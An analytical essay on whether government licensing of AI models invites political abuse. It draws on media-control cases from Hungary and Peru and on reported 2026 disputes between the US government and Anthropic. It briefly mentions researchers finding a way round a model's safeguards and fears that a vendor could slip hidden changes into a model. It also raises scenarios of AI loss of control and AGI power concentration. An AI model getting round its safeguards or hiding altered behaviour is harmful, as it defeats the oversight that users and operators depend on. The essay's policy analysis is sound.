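Klubrádió was a Budapest talk station that often criticised Orbán's government. Its regulator was the Media Council, whose members the ruling party had chosen under the 2010 media law. In 2011 the council awarded the station's frequency to a little-known competitor. Klubrádió fought the council in court for more than two years before obtaining a seven-year licence for another frequency. By then many advertisers had left, and the station had come to depend on donations from listeners.

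In September 2020 the council refused to renew the licence. Klubrádió had twice filed late reports on its programme quotas, such as how much Hungarian music it played, and the council said the law ruled out renewal after repeated violations. A Budapest court upheld the decision, and Klubrádió went off the air in February 2021 but continued online. The council also rejected Klubrádió's bid in the new competition for the frequency, citing errors in its programme plan and the company's weak finances.

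The council cited a specific rule for the refusal and the courts accepted it, so published reasons and a right of appeal were not enough to protect the station. Even where a minor rule allows no discretion, a regulator with discretion over enforcement can apply it strictly to one company and leniently to another. The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice in 2022, calling the refusal disproportionate and discriminatory. A proportionate penalty, perhaps a small fine, would have left the station on the air.

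### What silence cost in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's secret police under Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and journalists and kept receipts. He also filmed many of the payments, which gave him evidence against anyone who turned on him, including Fujimori. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid each group between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

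| Who took the bribes | Typical monthly payment | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, a rough estimate |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three best paid | More than $3 million |

The contract with Channel 2 let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast, and the channel needed his written approval for anything political.

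McMillan and Zoido argue that Montesinos paid television owners more than politicians or judges mainly because of how many of each he needed. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to switch parties and another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. On the Supreme Court he needed three of the five judges. If a politician or judge asked for too much, he could bribe another instead. But a single popular channel could expose him to the whole country even if he had bought all the others, so each owner could demand a high price. Television owners were also richer than judges, although their companies' heavy debts made them more willing to sell.

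Montesinos could also use the law against an owner who refused. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, was a naturalised Peruvian born in Israel. In 1997 his channel reported on torture by the secret police and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government revoked Ivcher's citizenship, and Peruvian law barred foreigners from owning television channels, so he could no longer own Channel 2. A compliant judge then gave control to minority shareholders, who later signed the contract with Montesinos. Ivcher said he had earlier turned down $19 million for a veto over the news. Protests followed in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government's interference with the press.

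Montesinos did not buy off Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers. Its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, valued its reputation, and Montesinos may also have thought the channel too small to matter. On 14 September 2000, opposition politicians released a video of him paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The other channels then broadcast it too. Fujimori soon fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

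One independent channel was not the only cause of Fujimori's fall. Economic growth had slowed, and the rigged election a few months earlier had already set off protests. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma survived protests after secret recordings of him came out the same year. Peru is also not a pure case of executive aggrandisement, since Fujimori had closed Congress in 1992 and gained control over the judges. But the bribes do show how much an experienced manipulator would pay to leave no gap in his control of television. For a government trying to control what AI models output about it, one widely available model outside its reach could be a similar gap.

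### Recent pressure in the United States and Europe

In September 2025 the American comedian Jimmy Kimmel commented on the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, criticised Kimmel on a podcast and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Nexstar, which owns many local stations, needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion purchase of a rival. Within hours of Carr's comments, Nexstar said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and the ABC network suspended it.

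Carr argued that companies using the public airwaves have a legal duty to serve the public interest, and he denied threatening anyone's licence. Nexstar said the FCC had not influenced its decision. Outsiders cannot establish whether the companies acted out of fear, because viewers were offended, or for both reasons, which is typical of compliance in advance. ABC brought Kimmel back after six days, following protests by viewers and criticism of Carr from both parties. The "public interest" is a very vague legal standard, but American companies also faced strong pressure not to comply.

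The European Union uses more formal means. In December 2025, the European Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million. It said X's paid blue checkmarks misled users and the company had failed to provide a proper register of advertisements or enough data for researchers. American officials called the fine an attack on free speech. Regulators can choose targets for political reasons even under detailed rules, as in Hungary. But X could see the charges against it and appeal to a court.

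Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the American government's power to punish AI developers has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has made this worry more concrete.

### Why drug, aircraft and reactor licences have been different

Democracies also license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations, and a refusal can cost the applicant billions of dollars. Yet it is hard to find clear cases in which a government refused such a licence because the owner supported the opposition. Such cases should be common if valuable licences and official discretion always led to political control.

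Part of the explanation is that products such as heart drugs don't criticise anyone, so a government has less to gain from refusing to license them than from closing a hostile broadcaster such as RCTV. But it could still refuse a licence to punish the company's owner.

The number of applicants seems less important. Hundreds of companies seek drug approvals, which makes unequal treatment easier to spot, while very few apply to build reactors, yet drug and nuclear licensing have similar records.

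Standards and procedures probably matter more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires controlled trials, works to deadlines and publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. For decades it did not routinely publish its refusal letters, but it gave the companies detailed reasons, which they could release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds public hearings, and no party may have more than three of its five seats.

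Courts have stepped in when politics influenced licensing decisions. In 2003 the FDA's advisers voted 23 to 4 to let pharmacies sell the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription, but the agency refused. In 2009 a federal judge found that political pressure had shaped the FDA's handling of the application, and in 2013 he ordered it to lift the remaining age limits. The correction took ten years, and it worked because the judge could compare the agency's treatment of Plan B with its usual practice.

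These protections are incomplete. In October 2024 the California Coastal Commission voted 6 to 4 against a plan for more SpaceX launches, after several members criticised Musk's political statements. The commission gave environmental reasons and said the launches needed a state permit. In November 2025 the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for much faster FDA reviews when they agreed with the White House to cut prices. The government wanted cheaper medicine, but the arrangement made the speed of a safety review part of a political bargain.

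These protections usually occur together, so the record cannot show which matters most. The Peruvian case suggests that what a licence covers offers little protection where judges can be bribed. Montesinos also promised Lucchetti, a Chilean pasta company, a favourable judgment in a dispute over building a factory.

Advanced AI has features of both groups. There are few applicants and each licence is worth a great deal, as with reactors, and millions of people learn about politics from the product, as they do from television. Drug reviewers can ask for a controlled trial, but AI reviewers have no equally settled test for when a model is too good at hacking to license.

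## The United States government's control of AI model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the American government began deciding when companies could release their most capable AI models, though it had no licensing law and no published test for when a model is too good at hacking. The first company it stopped was Anthropic, which was already suing the government over military contracts. Officials may have been hurriedly improvising a safety policy or using a new power against a company they disliked. There is much more evidence about their motives in the contract dispute than in the model releases.

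### An order that ruled out licences

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and a project to use it for cyber defence. The announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which AI systems are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

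Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. It would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered one
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30-day period precedes a model's release to the partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, not its release to the public. The order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

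Under one clause, these provisions do not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. Another clause, standard in executive orders, prevents anyone from suing the government on the basis of the order itself. If officials blocked a company's model, the company would need to challenge them under some other law.

The order also gives a good reason for early access. It set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. It also described a presidential memorandum of 5 June that ordered security agencies to make the best models widely available to their own staff.

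### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest public model, and Mythos 5 was its restricted counterpart. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The department used export controls, which in American law can also cover sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening.

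The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Without them, the model would perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had tried to block, and officials feared that attackers would use it. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were a last resort and that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Another official told Axios that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. By their account, the administration had a specific warning. But both officials spoke anonymously, and the government did not publicly identify a specific threat.

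Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things, and that people who defend computer systems did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. If they were right, withdrawing one model did little to stop attackers, who could switch to another. The ability could still be dangerous even if several models had it.

*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that officials wanted to block the model for Americans too, and knew that Anthropic could obey only by withdrawing it altogether. The commentary accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, and notes that Anthropic had wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. But it objects that officials acted after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, under a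 law written for other purposes.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. All of these terms concern security, but the agreement to coordinate on future models could cover almost anything. The two sides negotiated in private, so other developers could not learn how to avoid the same treatment.

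### OpenAI waits for permission

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested the limited release and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

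The delay was only 12 days, and OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its main product within hours, so a request was probably enough to make it comply. The request also left OpenAI with no order to challenge.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a right-leaning technology think tank, complained on the day of the limited launch that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. That is better evidence of improvisation than of a plan, but either way developers can only guess what will satisfy officials.

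### The August framework stays secret

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.) By that date, several senators had asked the administration for details, and Trump had announced a task force on AI.

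Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry officials most. These risks don't explain why the government would hide how long a review can last or how a company can contest the result.

As a hypothetical example of the harm, Conner says officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, without telling anyone. He presents no evidence that they have done this, but if they did, the public and the Democrats might not find out.

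### The Pentagon contract

The dispute over military contracts is much better documented, because two courts have examined it. Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin treated nearly all of them as undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed some intelligence work and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits technically. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with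 the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

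| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the new terms |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws |
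| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures before her court |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the government's actions were unlawful |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the designation under the second law |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The government's strongest argument is that a military must be free to choose its suppliers and able to rely on what it buys. Voters can remove a president, but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational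 risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Officials also had in mind an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

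### Why a California judge found retaliation

Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but she ruled against the government because it had done much more than change suppliers. Trump's ban covered agencies with no part in national security, and Hegseth's covered private business unrelated to the military.

Her finding that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism rests on several kinds of evidence:

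- **Dates.** The government's records contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the outcome.
- **Authorship.** Michael wrote the memo while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.
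- **Stated reasons.** The memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- **Changing claims.** Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the military was running them, and the government then relied on the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes.
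- **Later conduct.** The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract: "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos.

Hegseth had also threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel a company to supply it. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

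She concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and misapplied a 2010 law on supply-chain risks. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling does not cover the export controls on Fable 5, which the government imposed more than three months after the measures she reviewed.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

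Hegseth had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under it. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, ruled for the government. Judge Karen Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, dissented.

The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk in terms of an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that any person might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account of the opinion on the blog Bot Mutiny, Katsas held that the 2018 definition requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He found it irrelevant that Anthropic had no remote switch, because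 the company shapes each new version of Claude in training and the military will need new versions.

Katsas also worried that over-restricted models could shut down unexpectedly in combat and cause military operations to fail, which he called a "deeply sobering prospect" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Henderson read the law's verbs, which also include "maliciously introduce unwanted function", as describing deliberate and deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

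The two courts disagree more about motive than about the law. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law. But he found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin found that it punished the company for criticising the government in public. The government could easily have had both motives. Lin's evidence is more persuasive for the sweeping bans of 27 February, which went far beyond what ending a contract would require, while Katsas's explanation is more plausible for the narrower decision to keep Claude out of Pentagon systems.

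The broad reading of the 2018 law matters to every company that sells technology to the Pentagon. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling could let the government use a law meant to guard against foreign spies to coerce its suppliers. Contractors' associations had already told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

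Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's ruling set aside the designation under the 2010 law and blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors.

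### Which signs of political control are present?

Three signs seen in the broadcasting cases also appeared in 2026: wide discretion, secret reasons and compliance in advance. But almost all the evidence of a political purpose comes from the Pentagon dispute.

| Sign | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|
| Wide discretion | Yes: no public standard for approval | Yes, under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law |
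| Secret reasons | Yes: classified tests and private terms | At first, but much of the evidence came out in court |
| Compliance in advance | Probably, by OpenAI | Contractors feared they could be next |
| Punishment for criticism | Suspected, with no direct evidence | One court found it and another did not |
| Demands about political content | None reported | None reported |
| Independent review | None reported before the restrictions ended | Yes, by two courts |

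Several facts support the view that officials were improvising in June. They abandoned a purely voluntary approach ten days after Trump signed it, which suggests that the Amazon report took them by surprise. They lifted the restrictions within weeks. They also delayed OpenAI, which had announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic, so Anthropic was not the only company they restricted. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

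The events of February make it look suspicious that officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, but officials with no grudge might have done the same. OpenAI had not yet released its model and agreed to wait, while Anthropic's model was already in use and, according to the officials, the company had refused to pause it.

These events alone do not amount to the sustained attack on institutions that Scheppele warned of. Judges heard both of Anthropic's cases, and one judge ruled for the company. But Congress had not authorised the release controls or seen published criteria for judging them.

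### What evidence would settle the question?

Secrecy about hacking tests is weak evidence of a political motive, because officials concerned with safety would also keep the tests secret. Leaving an equally dangerous rival model alone would be stronger evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the two motives seem equally likely at first. If officials with a political motive would keep the tests secret 90 percent of the time and officials concerned with safety 80 percent of the time, learning that the tests are secret raises the probability of a political motive only from 50 to 53 percent. If officials with a political motive would leave the rival model alone 60 percent of the time and officials concerned with safety only 10 percent of the time, learning that they had done so would raise the probability from 50 to 86 percent.

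Independent testers could make that comparison by trying the same tasks on the other models available on 12 June. If the tests confirmed what Anthropic and the security experts said about those models' performance, officials would have to explain why they stopped only one company. They might have a good reason, such as knowing of a working way around Fable 5's safeguards but not around those of the other models.

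The dates on the Commerce Department's documents would also help test the government's safety explanation. Lin based much of her conclusion on a risk analysis that officials wrote after announcing their decision. A technical assessment of Fable 5 written before the evening of 12 June, by people with no part in the Pentagon dispute, would support the government's explanation. Records showing that officials spent those hours asking Anthropic for a pause or a repair would also support it. The explanation would be much weaker if officials had also asked for concessions on the military contract or on what Claude tells users about politics.

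Future decisions will provide further evidence of the government's purpose. If it is delaying releases to give defenders time, the delays should get shorter as agencies and companies fix their systems, and should not spread to models with no unusual hacking ability. Its choice of trusted partners should also follow security needs and show no pattern of favouring the president's allies. The government could publish the partners' names, the length of each review and the general reasons for it without revealing how to break into computers.

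## Does a government gate on AI make authoritarian rule more likely?

Even if the officials who held back AI models in June 2026 cared only about hackers, their successors will inherit the power they used. The case against a government gate is mostly about those successors, and it has five premises:

1. Advanced AI reduces a ruler's need for supporters, enforcers and taxpayers.
2. A gate gives its holder early access to the best AI and the power to deny it to rivals.
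3. Some future holder will want to abuse this power.
4. Existing checks will not stop the abuse in time.
5. The result will be hard to undo.

If all five are true, a country with a gate runs a greater risk of authoritarian rule than it would without one.

The evidence on whether AI reduces rulers' need for people is mixed so far. Chinese police hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, but no army can yet hold a capital without human soldiers, and most governments still rely on taxes. AI could also reduce this need without a gate, since a president could buy obedient software for the police and leave everyone else free to buy it too. The argument that a gate makes authoritarian rule more likely therefore depends on what the gate adds.

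### What a gate adds to powers that governments already have

The most serious objection to the argument is that a state that can ban a model or seize a company under existing law may gain little from a formal gate. Recent American events support this objection. The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 ten days after President Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licences. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of the software developer Mozilla, complains that nobody had written rules for switching a model off, and argues that this power needed governing rather than the model itself.

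A formal gate would still add to the government's power over AI. The government applied export controls to Fable 5 only after its release, whereas a permanent review would give officials access to every leading model before release, along with a staff who knew how to use it. Interference would also be less conspicuous. Security experts protested within days of the Fable 5 ban, but a refusal by an established agency would look routine, and a long delay might not look like a decision.

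A statute can reduce officials' power if it becomes the only lawful way to block a model. But if officials can still use export controls and threats over contracts, the statute gives them one more way to punish a company. The useful comparison is therefore with the unwritten gate that already exists.

The power to deny AI to rivals also depends on what else those rivals can get. Krikorian cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for an early version of Mythos. Around the time of the ban, two Chinese companies released strong models that anyone could download. An opposition party that officials had refused access could use one of these instead. It might be set back by only a few months, though that can matter a great deal before an election. The setback would be bigger if one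 model moved far ahead of the rest.

### Who would abuse it, and who would stop them

If each new administration has only a 5 percent chance of wanting to use the gate against its opponents, the chance that at least one of the next three will want to is 14 percent. For the next ten, it is 40 percent. The gate might also attract people who crave power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. He expects such people to seek jobs in the government departments that make licensing decisions.

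80,000 Hours notes that democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship, so most people who control a gate and want to abuse it will presumably fail to seize the state with it. But they can still do a lot of damage, as when Hungary's regulator took the radio station Klubrádió off the air while the country was still holding elections.

Whether anyone would stop officials from abusing these controls in time depends largely on what outsiders can see. A federal judge blocked some of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic within a month, but no court ruled on the Fable 5 controls before officials lifted them. If a company gives in to a demand made by phone, there may be no document for a judge to read and no one willing to sue. Rapid progress in AI would further weaken slow checks, because a model would be outdated by the time a court ruled on it a year later.

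A gate could also weaken the courts if officials kept the best models for themselves, because they would then have better legal research and investigators than the people they were pursuing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

The gate itself may not be hard to undo. England's Parliament ended press licensing in 1695 by letting a temporary act expire. A regime that used a gate to win power would be much harder to remove, even if it could not last forever.

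### The dangers of having no gate

Defenders of a gate reply that somebody always decides who gets a powerful model first. In April 2026 Anthropic made that decision for Mythos, withholding it from the public and using it in a cyber-defence programme called Project Glasswing (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #71*). Mozilla's Firefox developers had early access and fixed 271 bugs in a single release, according to Krikorian. That was a good use of the model, but voters had not chosen the people who selected the partners, and organisations left out had no way to appeal.

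Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares the danger from companies to that posed by the East India Company, which took on the powers of a state. He believes AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. If AGI improved itself very quickly, the first project to build it might determine what happened next for the whole world, and would share its power only if it chose to. Forethought calls this speculative. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, considers it unlikely but possible that AGI will concentrate the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down.

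Today's AI companies have no police or courts, and several of them compete with one another. Governments can also restrain them through competition law, liability and compulsory audits, none of which lets an official stop a release. Private power is therefore a good reason to regulate AI companies, but it justifies a gate only if these milder measures would fail.

A second argument for a gate is that it could prevent a disaster after which people would accept something much worse than a gate. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In July 2026, members of both parties responded to an AI incident with a milder proposal, a law that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under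 new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. An attack that killed thousands of people would create far more pressure to act, and a frightened legislature might not limit the power to emergencies.

This argument works only if a gate makes disasters less likely. Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to repair their systems, but withholding the model from defenders makes those repairs harder. By its own count, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source software projects by late May 2026, and the projects had fixed only 97 of them. If a disaster happened despite the gate, an emergency government would already have a system for controlling AI.

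### The narrow corridor

Defenders of a gate also argue that a weak state can endanger liberty as much as a strong one. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed this idea in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They plot the power of the state against the power of society on a graph. They call the state a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's book.

| Balance of power | Their name for the state | Example |
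|---|---|---|
| The state dominates society | Despotic Leviathan | China |
| The state is too weak to keep order or protect rights | Absent Leviathan | Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| A strong state faces an equally strong society | Shackled Leviathan | United Kingdom |

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where the power of the state and the power of society are in balance. To stay there, courts, newspapers, parties and unions have to become stronger whenever the state gains a new ability. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place. In Mann's terms, a state in the corridor has a lot of infrastructural power and little despotic power.

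*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score countries over time. The scores mostly agree with the book. They place Britain and the United States inside the corridor and show China leaving it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. This is weak confirmation, because the models were probably trained on text about the book.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could make the state too strong by making enforcement nearly perfect. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs, as many human drivers do at empty junctions. Police overlook most drivers who do this, but the software made it visible every time it did so. If AI made people's behaviour equally visible, laws that are tolerable because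 officers use discretion could become oppressive.

AGI could instead make the state too weak if private groups adopted it faster than governments did. Malicious groups could then disrupt elections or organise insurgencies, and the government might be unable to stop them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slow governments will break up or retreat to a few core functions unless they adapt.

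A government gate on AI strengthens the state. This helps if the greater danger is a state too weak to enforce its laws, but does harm if the state is already too strong. The effect also depends on whether society grows stronger too. A review that gives courts, legislators and the public reliable information about AI strengthens both state and society, while a secret review strengthens only the government. Bullock and colleagues accept that public safety may require limits on who can use some AI capabilities, but they regard centralised control as one of the main dangers of AI in government.

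The theory's weakness is that nobody can measure in advance how wide the corridor is or how close a country is to its edge. So someone who fears the president and someone who fears the AI companies can both accept the theory and reach opposite conclusions.

### Licences or open models

Supporters of licensing want officials to see a model before the public does because nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do. The 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* made this case and proposed safety standards and ways to enforce them, including licences.

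Amodei wants frontier models to go through mandatory testing, as aircraft do. Under his proposal, the government could block a release only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Two days after Anthropic published it, the government restricted Fable 5 without any of these limits.

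Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules it proposes. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* warns of regulatory capture, in which the rules end up protecting established companies from competition. The financial thresholds exempt small start-ups, which partly addresses this concern, but a challenger would have to start complying just as it became big enough to threaten the leaders.

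Howard opposes licences because they would widen the gap between people with full access to a model and people who can only use a restricted version. He argues that no one can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, so a regulator who demanded that guarantee would have to keep the full model from nearly everyone. He would rather regulate risky uses, such as AI in medicine, and allow models to be shared so that millions of people can help find and fix the dangers.

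Howard also claims that limits on training are impossible to enforce because people could connect their home computers to train a model together. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a licensing board would become the most powerful group in the world. Both could be true if the law stopped honest people while criminals and rich organisations got round it, which is roughly what he expects. But home computers are a less promising alternative now that leading developers each use the equivalent of about a million data-centre chips.

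Sharing models openly would make political favouritism much harder, but nobody could withdraw a dangerous model after its release. That may be acceptable for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to repair their software. It is a bigger problem for biological weapons, where Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how the two sides' arguments fit together. Suppose a country could come under authoritarian rule in three ways during the next 20 years. Let *s* be the chance that a government trying to entrench itself by controlling AI would succeed if it had a formal gate.

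| Route to authoritarian rule | Risk without a gate | Risk with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| A government tries to entrench itself through control of AI and succeeds | 30% × 10% = 3% | 30% × *s* |
| The leaders of an AI company take control of the state | 2% | 1% |
| An AI disaster leads to lasting emergency rule | 20% × 10% = 2% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| **Total** | **7%** | **2% + 30% × *s*** |

The gate halves both the risk from companies and the chance of a disaster, but leaves the chance that a government will try to entrench itself at 30 percent. The total risk then depends on how much the gate helps such a government.

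| What the gate does for an abusive government | *s* | Total risk with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Hinders it, because a strict law replaces looser powers | 5% | 3.5% |
| Makes no difference | 10% | 5% |
| Helps it a little | 16.7% | 7% |
| Helps it a lot, because officials can act in secret | 30% | 11% |

With these numbers, the gate is worth having if it raises an abusive government's chance of success by less than 6.7 percentage points. If an attempt by such a government were twice as likely, the limit would be 3.3 points. If the gate prevented no disasters and did nothing to restrain companies, any increase would make it harmful.

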